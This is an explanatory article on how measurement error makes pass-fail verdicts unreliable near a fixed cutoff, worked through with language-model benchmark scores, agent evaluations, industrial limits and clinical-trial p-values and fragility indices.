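# Pass-fail verdicts when the measured value lies near a fixed cutoff

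## What is a fixed cutoff, and when is a result too close to it?

A fixed cutoff is a value, chosen before measurement, that determines whether a result passes or fails. For example, a factory's waste water passes inspection if it contains no more than a set amount of mercury, and a company clears an AI model for release if the model scores below a set mark on a test of dangerous skills. Every measurement has some error, which rarely matters when the result is far from the cutoff but may determine the verdict when the result is close to it.

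Suppose a buyer wants a language model that answers at least 80% of the questions in some field correctly, and tests a candidate on 400 of them. The cutoff is 80%. The model gets 324 right, so the measured value is 81% and the verdict is "pass". With five fewer correct answers, the model would have scored 79.75% and failed.

The buyer has no special interest in those 400 questions. They stand in for all the questions of the same kind that users might ask, and the share of those that the model would get right is the true value: the quantity one wants to know, which the measurement estimates with error. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a measured value. For answers marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, in which s is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions:

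SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

The standard error here is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 400), or about 2 percentage points, which is equivalent to eight questions. The model exceeded the cutoff by four questions.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured value to 1.96 above it, or from about 77% to about 85% in the example. A model with a true value of either 78% or 84% could quite easily get 324 questions right. So although the verdict is "pass", the data fit a true value on either side of the cutoff.

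The 95% figure, which people often misread, describes the procedure. If the buyer repeated the test many times, each time with 400 fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. This does not mean that the true value has a 95% probability of lying between 77% and 85%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that a probability of that kind comes from a Bayesian credible interval, which also needs an assumption about which values were plausible before the test.

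The simple formula can understate uncertainty. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its 95% intervals for tests of 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, or every question wrong, the interval shrinks to a single point. This matters for safety tests, where the count of bad outcomes is often zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that calculates the error from each candidate true value instead of from the observed score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores. The choice makes little difference for 324 out of 400, where the Wilson interval runs from 76.9% to 84.5% and the simple one from 77.2% to 84.8%.

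### What more data can and cannot fix

The gap between the measured value and the true value has two parts. JCGM, the committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. Systematic error is the part that would remain after averaging infinitely many repeats.

A larger test reduces the random error, but slowly, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. To halve the standard error in the example, from 2 points to 1, the buyer needs 1,600 questions. If the score stayed at 81%, the buyer would need about 5,900 questions for the whole 95% interval to lie above 80%.

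The kind of data the buyer adds also matters. Miller divides the random error in a model's score into two parts. One comes from which questions were chosen, and the other from how the model happened to answer them, since a language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Asking each question several times reduces only the second part. In his worked example, with right-or-wrong scores and question difficulty spread evenly, re-asking can remove at most two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error), and only new questions can reduce the rest.

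New questions help less when they resemble the old ones. DROP, a reading test for language models, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Repeated trials can cause the same problem. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), many trials shared a prompt and a game, and intervals that allowed for this were wider than the simple ones by a median factor of 4.1. If the buyer's 400 questions came in related groups and the true standard error were three times the simple one, the interval around 81% would run from about 69% to 93%.

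A larger sample does not reduce systematic error. If a faulty scoring script adds three undeserved correct answers for every 100 questions, the score will average 3 points too high whether the test has 400 questions or 40,000. The longer test only narrows the interval around the wrong number. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) is devoted to finding and repairing *unearned passes* in tests of AI agents. A larger sample also does not fix a mismatch between the test and the use. Testers usually reach a model through its API, the connection meant for other software, while most people use a chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns against treating the two as interchangeable. If a buyer cares about the chatbot but tests the API, adding questions only makes the estimate of performance through the API more precise.

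An ordinary confidence interval covers only random error. *Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2012), the standard guide to pass-fail decisions in the measurement sciences, assumes that the laboratory has already corrected every significant systematic effect it recognises. Any unrecognised systematic error remains in the measured value, and the interval does not account for it.

All of this assumes that the tester has decided which true value to estimate, which is less obvious for AI tests than for mercury in water. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, addresses this point. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, a score may estimate *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on exactly the questions in the test, or *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on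 the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they must allow for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test itself while the evidence for a difference beyond it remains too weak. The interval of 77% to 85% is for generalized accuracy, so it would be too wide for a buyer who cared only about those 400 questions.

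### False passes, false fails and the borderline zone

A false pass is a pass given when the true value is on the failing side of the cutoff, and a false fail is a fail given when the true value is on the passing side. If the true value for the buyer's model is 79%, its score of 81% is a false pass. OIML calls these errors "false acceptance" and "false rejection", and notes that some people call a false acceptance a "false positive". That term can be confusing in safety work, where a "positive" may also mean that the test found something dangerous.

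Because the true value is unknown, one can calculate the risk that a verdict is false but can't tell whether it is. OIML calculates this risk from the number of standard errors between the measured value and the cutoff. In the example, the measured value is 1 point above the cutoff and the standard error is 1.96 points, so the distance is about half a standard error. If the errors are normally distributed and the buyer knew almost nothing about the model beforehand, the probability that its true value is below 80% is about 30%. This is different from the probability that a second test would give the opposite verdict. When the measured value is exactly on the cutoff, the risk is 50%, whichever verdict the rule gives.

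A more precise instrument does not lower that 50%. It only narrows the range of values over which a wrong verdict is a serious possibility, as Ferrero, Jetti and colleagues (2023) observe in *A method to consider a maximum admissible risk in decision-making procedures*. They distinguish the easy case, in which the interval lies entirely on one side of the cutoff, from the case they call critical, in which the cutoff falls inside the interval.

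The borderline zone is the range of measured values around the cutoff in which error could plausibly have decided the verdict. A common definition includes every measured value whose 95% interval contains the cutoff. For a test of 400 questions with a cutoff of 80%, the zone then runs from 304 to 334 correct answers (76% to 83.5%). With 1,600 questions, it shrinks to roughly 78% to 82%. The zone's edges also depend on the interval level chosen. With 99% intervals, the zone for 400 questions would run from about 74.5% to 84.5%. The verdict on a score just outside the zone is therefore not much more certain than the verdict on one just inside.

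A significance test also compares a measured value with a fixed cutoff. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those seen if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. Bowyer and colleagues explain that, in standard tests, a result is significant at 0.05 exactly when the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, or whatever other value the researcher is testing against. The buyer's interval includes 80%, so the model's score passed the 80% cutoff but does not differ significantly from it.

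Which side of the cutoff counts as passing depends on what the limit is for.

| Measured quantity | A pass means | A false pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers, bar at 80% | 80% or more | The buyer gets a weaker model than the bar calls for |
| Bursting strength of a drinks can, limit 490 kPa | 490 kPa or more | A weak can goes on sale |
| Mercury in waste water, limit 10 ng/L | 10 ng/L or less | Polluted water flows out |
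| AI model's score on a test of dangerous skills | Below the limit | A dangerous model goes ahead without extra protection |

OIML gives the limits for the can and the mercury as illustrations. The last row needs the most care because a model passes by scoring *below* the limit. The limit stands for a capability threshold, which AI developers' safety frameworks define as a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. If the limit were 80%, a score of 81% would be a fail and 79% a pass, but the interval around either score would extend to both sides of the limit.

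### Three ways to get a different verdict

A fresh set of 400 questions from the same source may change the verdict. It would contain a few more hard or easy questions, and the model would have better or worse luck with its answers. Five fewer correct answers would turn this pass into a fail, and the typical random error is eight questions.

Analyzing the same data differently can also change the verdict. Suppose 300 of the questions are about chemistry and 100 about physics, and the model got 252 of the chemistry questions (84%) and 72 of the physics questions (72%) right. An analyst who gives every question equal weight reports 324 out of 400, or 81%. One who gives the two subjects equal weight, perhaps because users will ask about both equally often, reports 78%, and the model fails. Both calculations are valid, but they measure slightly different things, and "at least 80% correct" doesn't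 specify which the buyer meant. A confidence interval around either figure doesn't account for this choice.

The buyer could also have set a different cutoff, such as 82%. The same 324 answers would then have failed, though it would be hard to name a problem that occurs at 81% and disappears at 82%. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of falling short. It leaves that choice outside the guide's scope, and the limit enters the calculations as a constant.

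### Why people draw a line at all

Cutoffs rarely occur in nature, because harm and the evidence for it usually increase gradually. A can that bursts at 489 kPa is almost exactly as safe as one that bursts at 491 kPa, and water does not become poisonous when its mercury content rises from 10 to 11 nanograms per litre.

The action, however, is often yes or no. The factory ships the can or scraps it, and the developer releases the model or holds it back. Ferrero and colleagues say that most decisions based on measurements, if not all, come down to comparing a result with a threshold or a range. To turn graded evidence into a yes-or-no action, someone has to draw a line, whether or not they write it down.

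Writing the cutoff down beforehand also lets other people check the verdict. OIML describes a test of conformity as measuring the property, comparing the result with the requirement, and deciding what to do next. In practice, the last two steps usually follow a decision rule that the parties have stated in advance, including how they will treat measurement uncertainty. An outsider who has the rule and the measured value can then work out what the verdict should have been, and a manufacturer cannot quietly change the cutoff after a disappointing reading. People disagree about whether this is worth the arbitrary verdicts close to the cutoff.

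The simplest rule compares the measured value directly with the limit and makes no further allowance for error. OIML calls it "simple acceptance", or "shared risk", because the producer and the user both agree to accept the wrong verdicts it will sometimes give. The buyer in the example used this rule, perhaps without realizing it.

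## How often would a repeat measurement reverse the verdict?

Suppose the buyer doubts the score of 81% and tests the same model again on 400 new questions. The chance of a different verdict depends on how many standard errors separate the model's true score from the cutoff.

### The chance for a given true value

A measured value is the true value plus a random error, and the model passes if the sum reaches the cutoff. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a pass is

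p = Φ( (true value − cutoff) / SE )

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) about 0.98. For a true value of 81%, the standard error is 1.96 points, so the distance to the cutoff is 0.51 standard errors and the model passes about 70% of the time.

Two independent tests disagree if the model passes and then fails, or fails and then passes. Each outcome has probability p(1 − p), so the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p).

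| True value | Distance from 80% in standard errors | Chance of a pass | Chance that two tests disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | −0.97 | 17% | 28% |
| 79% | −0.49 | 31% | 43% |
| 80% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 81% | 0.51 | 70% | 42% |
| 82% | 1.04 | 85% | 25% |
| 84% | 2.18 | 98.5% | 3% |

The chance that a repeat measurement reverses the verdict is highest when the true value is exactly on the cutoff. It is then one half, however many questions the test has. The chance falls quickly away from the cutoff, dropping from 42% to 3% as true ability rises from 81% to 84%. The same figures apply to a test of dangerous skills, where a model passes by scoring below the limit, because swapping the chances of passing and failing, p and 1 − p, leaves their product unchanged.

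Two matching verdicts can both be wrong. For example, a model with a true value of 79% passes twice in a row about 10% of the time.

The normal formula is an approximation, and it is less accurate for short tests. For 400 questions and a true value of 81%, it gives a 70% chance of a pass, while an exact binomial calculation gives 72%. For 20 questions and the same true value, with 16 correct answers needed, the formula gives 55% and the exact calculation 67%, mainly because a score of exactly 80% passes and is common on a test that short. The exact calculation is therefore safer for tests with few questions. Bowyer and colleagues note that specialised tests for language models often have only tens to hundreds of questions per task, because expert questions are expensive to write.

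### The chance when only the score is available

The buyer does not know the true value and has only the score of 81%. The first score and a second one each contain an error of their own. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the difference between the two scores has a variance of SE² + SE², or 2 × SE². Its standard deviation is √2 × SE, which in the example is about 2.8 points. With no prior information about the model, the first score x is the best guess at the second, and

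chance that a repeat passes = Φ( (x − cutoff) / (√2 × SE) )

For x = 81% this gives 64%, so a repeat would reverse the verdict about 36% of the time. This is higher than the 30% chance that the true value is below 80%, because the repeat also has measurement error.

A score of 335 correct answers (83.75%) is just above the borderline zone, but a repeat would still fall below 80% about 7 or 8 times in 100. A p-value exactly at the significance level has no margin, so by the same reasoning a repeat has about an even chance of not being significant.

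"No prior information" is a strong assumption. Suppose earlier models from the same developer had true values averaging 76%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the buyer expects the new one to be similar. Combining that expectation with the score of 81% gives a best estimate of 79.5% for the true value. The chance that a repeat passes drops from 64% to 42%, so although the model passed the first time, it is more likely to fail than pass a repeat.

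Choosing the best scorer out of many has a similar effect, since the top score is probably due partly to luck. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 language models on Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and for whom. The leader, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7%. The cutoff was 95%, raised from 90% after earlier results were in. The 95% interval for the model's score runs from 87.1% to 96.0%, which includes both the old and new cutoffs.

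Compared directly with the cutoffs, the score would pass at 90% and fail at 95%. The formula above gives roughly a 20% chance that 137 fresh questions would reverse the pass, and a 23% chance that they would reverse the fail. Both figures treat the top-scoring model as if it were the only one tested. As Epstein points out, the highest of 28 noisy scores is more likely than the others to be high by chance, so the pass at 90% is more likely to be reversed than the formula indicates, and the fail at 95% is less likely to be.

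### How many questions it takes to resolve a margin

A cautious buyer may want more than a score above 80% and ask for data that show, with 95% confidence, that the true value is above 80%. For that, the score must exceed the cutoff by 1.645 standard errors. (The figure is 1.645 and not 1.96 because only errors in one direction matter here.) A model whose true value lay exactly at that point would reach it only half the time. To succeed 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true value must be another 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.487 in all. If d is the distance from the true value to the cutoff, setting d equal to 2.487 standard errors and solving for the number of questions gives

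n ≈ 2.487² × s(1 − s) / d²

With s near 0.8, the top of the fraction is about 0.99. For a true value of 81%, d is 0.01 and the buyer needs roughly 10,000 questions. The distance enters as a square, so halving it quadruples the work:

| True value | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 80.5% | about 40,000 |
| 81% | about 10,000 |
| 82% | about 2,500 |
| 85% | about 400 |

The buyer's 400 questions are about the right number for testing a model at 85%, but with a model at 81%, the test would produce the proof the buyer wants only about one time in eight.

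The 5,900 questions mentioned earlier were enough only if the score stayed at 81%. A model whose true score is 81% will score lower about half the time, and 5,900 questions would then be too few. The same caution applies to Epstein's estimate that about 350 questions would put the leader's whole interval below 95% if the leader kept scoring 92.7%. Epstein also warns against adding questions in batches and checking the interval after each one with no maximum fixed in advance. Each check is another chance for a lucky or unlucky run to decide the verdict, so the true error rate rises above the stated one.

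Sometimes the cutoff is itself a measured value. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes practice among large AI developers, including "relative" assessments, in which a developer checks whether a new model scores consistently lower on, for example, biology tests than a model already judged safe enough to release. Both scores then contain error, and if their standard errors are equal, the factor of √2 applies again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates this for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and two such models' scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level.

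Comparing the models question by question lowers the 11 points in Wang's example to 8, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models and that shared difficulty cancels out. Averaging many answers to each question as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Miller's sample-size formula for such paired comparisons also has the square of the distance in the denominator. In his worked example, which assumes no randomness in the answers themselves, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions.

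### Rerunning the same questions or drawing new ones

All the repeats so far have used fresh questions. It is cheaper to run the old ones again, but that measures a different error. Of the two parts of random error that Miller separates, Wang calls the one from the model's answers *prediction noise* and the one from the choice of questions *data noise*. Their variances add up to the total:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

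Rerunning a model on the same questions shows only the prediction noise, which is the variation in its answers from run to run. If a model answers each of 100 true-or-false questions the same way every time and gets 52 right, every rerun will give 52, and the verdict at a 50% cutoff will never change. On a new set of 100 questions, however, the score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the verdict would reverse nearly 40% of the time.

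Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much a repeat measurement changes that score. Keller and colleagues compared word problems about small tables of data with questions about whether logical arguments were valid. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each task. The models answered more consistently when the same table question was repeated than when the same logic question was, but their performance varied more across table questions. Rerunning the same questions would therefore tend to change the logic score more, while using a new set of questions would tend to change the table score more.

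Prediction noise can be large for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve combinations of model, settings and scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools), running each ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten identical runs, depending on the combination. One agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, averaged 23.9% and ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, so with a cutoff near 24% it would have passed on some runs and failed on others.

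The standard deviation across that agent's ten runs was 1.4 points, while the usual formula for 500 tasks gives a total standard error of 1.9 points. On these figures, variation between reruns accounts for a little over half of the total variance, and the choice of tasks accounts for the rest. An evaluator who treated the spread between reruns as the whole error would report too narrow an interval for performance on similar tasks.

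Setting the model's *temperature* to zero does not always remove prediction noise. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. But Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points for some agents at temperature zero, because of rounding and the way servers process requests in batches. Small differences early in a run grew into different solution strategies. Setting the temperature to zero also changed the success rate being measured, with one agent solving 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

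Another reason Miller advises against the practice is that it can increase the data noise, which rerunning can't reduce. If a model's chances of getting true-or-false questions right are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then at temperature zero it always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. That removes the prediction noise but triples the data noise.

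Results on short factual questions may be steadier. In a July test of one model at temperature zero, Epstein found that two identical runs agreed on 276 of 284 results.

A total score can also be stable when the results that make it up are not. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of one mid-range model on 32 programming scenarios. The overall quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9, but the model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16. A rule that required a pass on a particular scenario would be much less repeatable than a rule based on the total.

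### Questions that come in groups

As the DROP example showed, related questions carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Survey statisticians express the loss as a *design effect*, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all succeed or fail together). Grouping multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect.

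Suppose the buyer's 400 questions come in 40 groups of ten, with ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the questions give as much information as about 108 independent ones, and the standard error nearly doubles. For a true value of 84%, the chance that two tests disagree rises from 3% to about 22%. For a true value of 81%, it rises only from 42% to 48%, since it was already near its maximum. Grouping therefore most affects the verdicts that had looked secure. It also increases the number of questions needed for a model at 81% from 10,000 to about 37,000, if the new questions come in groups of the same kind.

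Measured values of ρ vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a ρ of about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which turns each school mathematics problem into a template and fills it with different names and numbers. A score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they all came from just 10 templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, and with 10 templates it contained the true value only 51% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories, ρ was only about 0.04, but taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

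For DROP, Miller used clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of grouping from the test results. This correction raised the standard error by about 10% on RACE-H, a reading test, and by 88% on MGSM, which poses the same math questions in several languages.

The correction works only when there are enough groups. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were also too narrow on small tests. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole groups from the test data. With 10 templates, its 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time. When all 40 SWE-bench tasks came from a single repository, the intervals never contained it, because data from one repository can't show how repositories differ.

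Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data, such as a pilot or the published results of earlier models, and using it to widen the ordinary interval. For scores based on single attempts, this brought coverage on the grouped tests to between 93% and 98%. It worked less well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. With 10 templates, the widened intervals for those scores contained the true value only 76% of the time.

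## What does a pre-registered test settle when its result lands near the significance line?

A medical trial that relies on a significance test faces a problem similar to the buyer's. Many researchers now register the test before they see the data, which keeps them from picking whichever test gives the answer they want. But registration doesn't reduce the random error that decides which side of the line a close result falls on.

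### What the test does and what pre-registration adds

Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo on some scale of symptoms. The researchers start from the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the drug has no effect, and choose a significance level of 0.05. The trial then gives an estimated effect of 25 points with a standard error of 10. Dividing one by the other gives a z-score:

z = estimate / SE = 25 / 10 = 2.5

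If the drug had no effect, z would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. In a two-sided test, which counts deviations in either direction, the significance line is at z = 1.96, so a result of z = 2.5 (p = 0.012) is significant. In a one-sided test, which counts only effects in a direction named beforehand, the line is at 1.645.

The significance level is also an error rate. If the drug has no effect and the researchers run one test, they will call the result significant 5% of the time. That rate holds only if the data did not influence the choice of test. Researchers who ran five independent tests of drugs that have no effect and reported the best result would report a significant result 23% of the time. Pre-registration lets a reader check that the reported test is the planned one.

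In a 2025 trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 novices access to language models and the internet, gave 76 others the internet alone, and counted how many completed a series of laboratory tasks. They registered the trial before the participants started, and registered a detailed analysis plan later, while still blind to group assignments. The original registration named a z-test, which relies on a normal approximation. Too few participants succeeded for that approximation to be suitable, so the later plan replaced the z-test with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly. The researchers also relaxed the success criterion for one task after the study had ended. Both changes came before unblinding, so if the blinding held, nobody could have chosen them for their effect on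 the comparison.

The plan also determined which of two verdicts on the cell culture task counted. Among everyone randomised, 68.8% of the language-model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, with a one-sided p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the p-value was 0.025. The plan had made the first comparison the main one, so the verdict was "not significant". (How far a choice of analysis can move a result is a question of its own.)

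A pre-registered plan makes p = 0.051 a fail and stops the researchers from switching to another test that gives p = 0.049. But both results support a real effect about equally well. Their z-scores are 1.951 and 1.969, less than 0.02 standard errors apart. In the buyer's test of 400 questions, that difference would be about one seventh of a question.

### How often a significant result repeats

In 1992 the statistician Steven Goodman calculated the chance that an identical second study would also be significant. As Senn (2002), in *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence*, recounts, the answer for a first p-value of exactly 0.05 is 50%, the same even chance as for any result exactly on its cutoff. For other p-values, if the true effect equals the estimate,

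chance that a repeat is significant ≈ Φ( z − 1.96 )

A p-value of 0.005, a tenth of the conventional 0.05 threshold, corresponds to z = 2.81, which is 0.85 above the significance line. Even if the first estimate were exactly right, a repeat test would have only about an 80% chance of reaching significance, since Φ(0.85) ≈ 0.80, and about one such result in five would fail to repeat. Allowing for error in the first estimate means dividing the distance by √2, as with the buyer's repeat test, which lowers the chance to 73%.

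Both calculations are too optimistic for typical medical trials. In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) collected the z-scores of 23,551 trials from the Cochrane Database, a library of reviews of medical treatments. Each z-score is the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus random noise with a variance of 1. They removed the spread due to noise to estimate how the true effects were distributed, assuming that small effects are more common than large ones, and then simulated repeats of the trials.

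| p-value of the first trial | If the true effect equals the estimate | Allowing for error in the estimate | Estimate from the Cochrane trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 50–73% | 50–67% | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 73–80% | 67–73% | 48% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 80–91% | 73–83% | 58% |
| Below 0.001 | over 91% | over 83% | 86% |

The last column is mostly lower because a trial that reaches significance has usually overestimated the effect. Half the trials had a power of 13% or less to detect the true effect, so a significant result from one of them was usually due partly to luck. For p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, the median overestimate was 56%.

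If a trial ended with p = 0.05 and its estimate of the effect was exactly right, a repeat would need about twice as many patients as the original to have an 80% chance of significance. If the estimate was 56% too high, the repeat would need about five times as many as the original.

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, reached a similar figure from a different source, 326,060 z-scores in the abstracts of medical papers. They fitted their model only to z-scores of at least 2.1 because abstracts tend to leave out non-significant results, and they assumed that the size of a z-score no longer affected publication above that point. For a trial of infection control with p = 0.03, they estimated a 31% to 33% chance that a repeat would be significant, whereas Goodman's calculation would give about 60%.

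Those repeats are modelled, but actual repeats have not succeeded much more often. *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication* (2025) cites a success rate of 36.1% in the Open Science Collaboration's study, which repeated published psychology experiments. The original p-values were not all close to 0.05, so the match with the 37% in the table is partly a coincidence.

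Goodman took his result as a sign that p-values overstate the evidence against the null hypothesis. Senn accepts the arithmetic but rejects that conclusion, because the chance of a significant repeat depends on the size of the second trial, which has nothing to do with what the first one found. After a one-sided p-value of 0.05 and with no other information, that chance is 50% if the second trial is the same size as the first, and it approaches 95% as the second trial gets larger. Senn also argues that a modest repeat probability is desirable. If one low p-value almost guaranteed another, researchers could expect stronger combined evidence before they ran the second trial, and an anticipated result would count for nearly as much as an actual one. *Modest replication probabilities of p-values–desirable, not regrettable* (2025) revived Senn's letter in response to newer proposals for reinterpreting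 p-values.

The Cochrane estimates support Senn. For p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, the estimated effect was in the right direction 95% of the time, although only 37% of repeats would be significant. A non-significant repeat is therefore weak evidence that the original finding was a fluke.

### When two studies get different verdicts

Suppose a second trial of the drug estimates an effect of 10 points, again with a standard error of 10. Its p-value is 0.32, so the first trial's result is significant and the second's is not. That difference is not enough to conclude that the drug worked in the first group of patients and not in the second, or to start looking for a reason.

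Gelman and Stern (2006) use these numbers to show the mistake in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. The trials differ by 15 points, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the difference is only 1.06 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.29). Two trials would often differ by that much even if the drug had the same effect in both groups.

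Two p-values can lie far from 0.05 on opposite sides even when the results don't differ significantly from each other. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most researchers would read as no evidence and strong evidence. The z-scores are 1.28 and 2.81, so if they came from identical experiments, the difference between them would be 1.1 standard errors. Moving the significance line would not make comparing verdicts reliable. Finding out whether two effects differ requires testing the difference itself, and a pre-registered study can include that test in its plan.

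### The fragility index

Doctors often find standard errors hard to interpret, and some have proposed counting patients instead. The fragility index is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a trial's significant result to become non-significant. Researchers calculate it by taking the group with fewer events, such as heart attacks, changing one patient at a time from "no event" to "event", and rerunning Fisher's exact test after each change until the p-value reaches 0.05.

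Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, compare two imaginary trials. In the first, 1 of 100 patients on a drug has a heart attack, against 9 of 100 on a placebo. In the second, 200 of 4,000 patients on the drug have one, against 250 of 4,000 on the placebo. Both trials have a p-value of 0.02. One more heart attack in the drug group would raise the small trial's p-value to 0.06 but make no meaningful difference to the large trial's.

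They then calculated the index for 399 trials that five leading medical journals had published between 2004 and 2010. All had two groups of equal intended size and reported a significant result in the abstract. The median index was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. LIMIT-2, a trial of magnesium for suspected heart attacks, had 2,316 patients, a p-value of 0.04 and an index of 1. A later trial of more than 58,000 patients found no benefit.

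Critics object that the index contains little that the p-value and the size of the trial do not. *Randomised Controlled Trials* (2022) calls it merely a transformation of the p-value, and a short calculation shows why. When the groups are equal and events are uncommon, the difference between the two event counts has a standard error of about √E, where E is the total number of events. Each patient changed reduces the difference by one, so

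fragility index ≈ (z − 1.96) × √E

The formula gives about 1 for the small imaginary trial and about 9 for the large one. Both results are about 0.4 standard errors past the line, but a standard error corresponds to 3 patients in the small trial and 21 in the large one. The formula also comes close to the published data. For the median trial, which had 112 events, it gives about 2 at p = 0.03 and 9 at p = 0.005. Walsh and colleagues found medians of 3 for p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and 11 for those between 0.001 and 0.01.

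A low fragility index need not mean a badly run trial. A trial planned for 80% power has an expected z-score of about 2.8, which gives an expected index of about 9 with 112 events and about 4 with 25. Small indices are common in fields where trials are small. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery*, a review of 84 fragility studies, found that the typical median across subspecialties was 3. For non-significant trials, the equivalent number of changes needed to reach significance was 5. *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it* reports a median of 1.5 in paediatric surgery and argues against using the index to judge trials at all.

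Evidence is mixed on how closely the fragility index follows the p-value. In 66 trials of premature babies, *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates* found a correlation of −0.857 between the two. *The fragility index*, on trials in head and neck cancer, found only −0.367 and argues that the index therefore provides information that p-values don't. Part of the gap may arise because the first figure is a rank correlation, while the second measures how well a straight line fits a curved relationship. The formula also implies that two trials with the same p-value should have different indices if they have different numbers of events.

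Some users go further and treat a result as too fragile if its index is below a chosen number. *Fragility measures for typical cases* points out that this is a stricter significance test. An index above zero means that p is below 0.05, and requiring an index above 3, for example, means requiring a smaller p-value. Trials will land close to this new cutoff too.

The index is most useful when compared with the number of patients missing from the data, which a p-value does not take into account. In 53% of the 306 trials that clearly reported how many patients they lost track of, that number exceeded the trial's index. The figure falls to 43% if we count only patients missing from the group with fewer events. Even in these trials, the verdict would change only if enough of those missing patients had events and events among patients missing from the other group did not offset them.

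### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

The main outcome of the trial by Hong and colleagues was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The one-sided p-value was 0.759, far above the significance line. A reader might conclude that the models made no difference.

The data do not support such a firm conclusion. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. With five successes in the internet group, the other group would have needed 13 (17%) for a significant result on Fisher's test, since 12 would have given p = 0.064.

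The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with language models, much higher than they observed, and chose their sample to have 90% power to detect that difference. At the observed rates, they estimate that the trial had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds of success and about 36% power to detect a doubling, so it would have missed a real doubling nearly two times in three. This situation is common. In the Cochrane data, 71% of the trials had p-values above 0.05, and van Zwet and colleagues conclude that such results often correspond to important effects.

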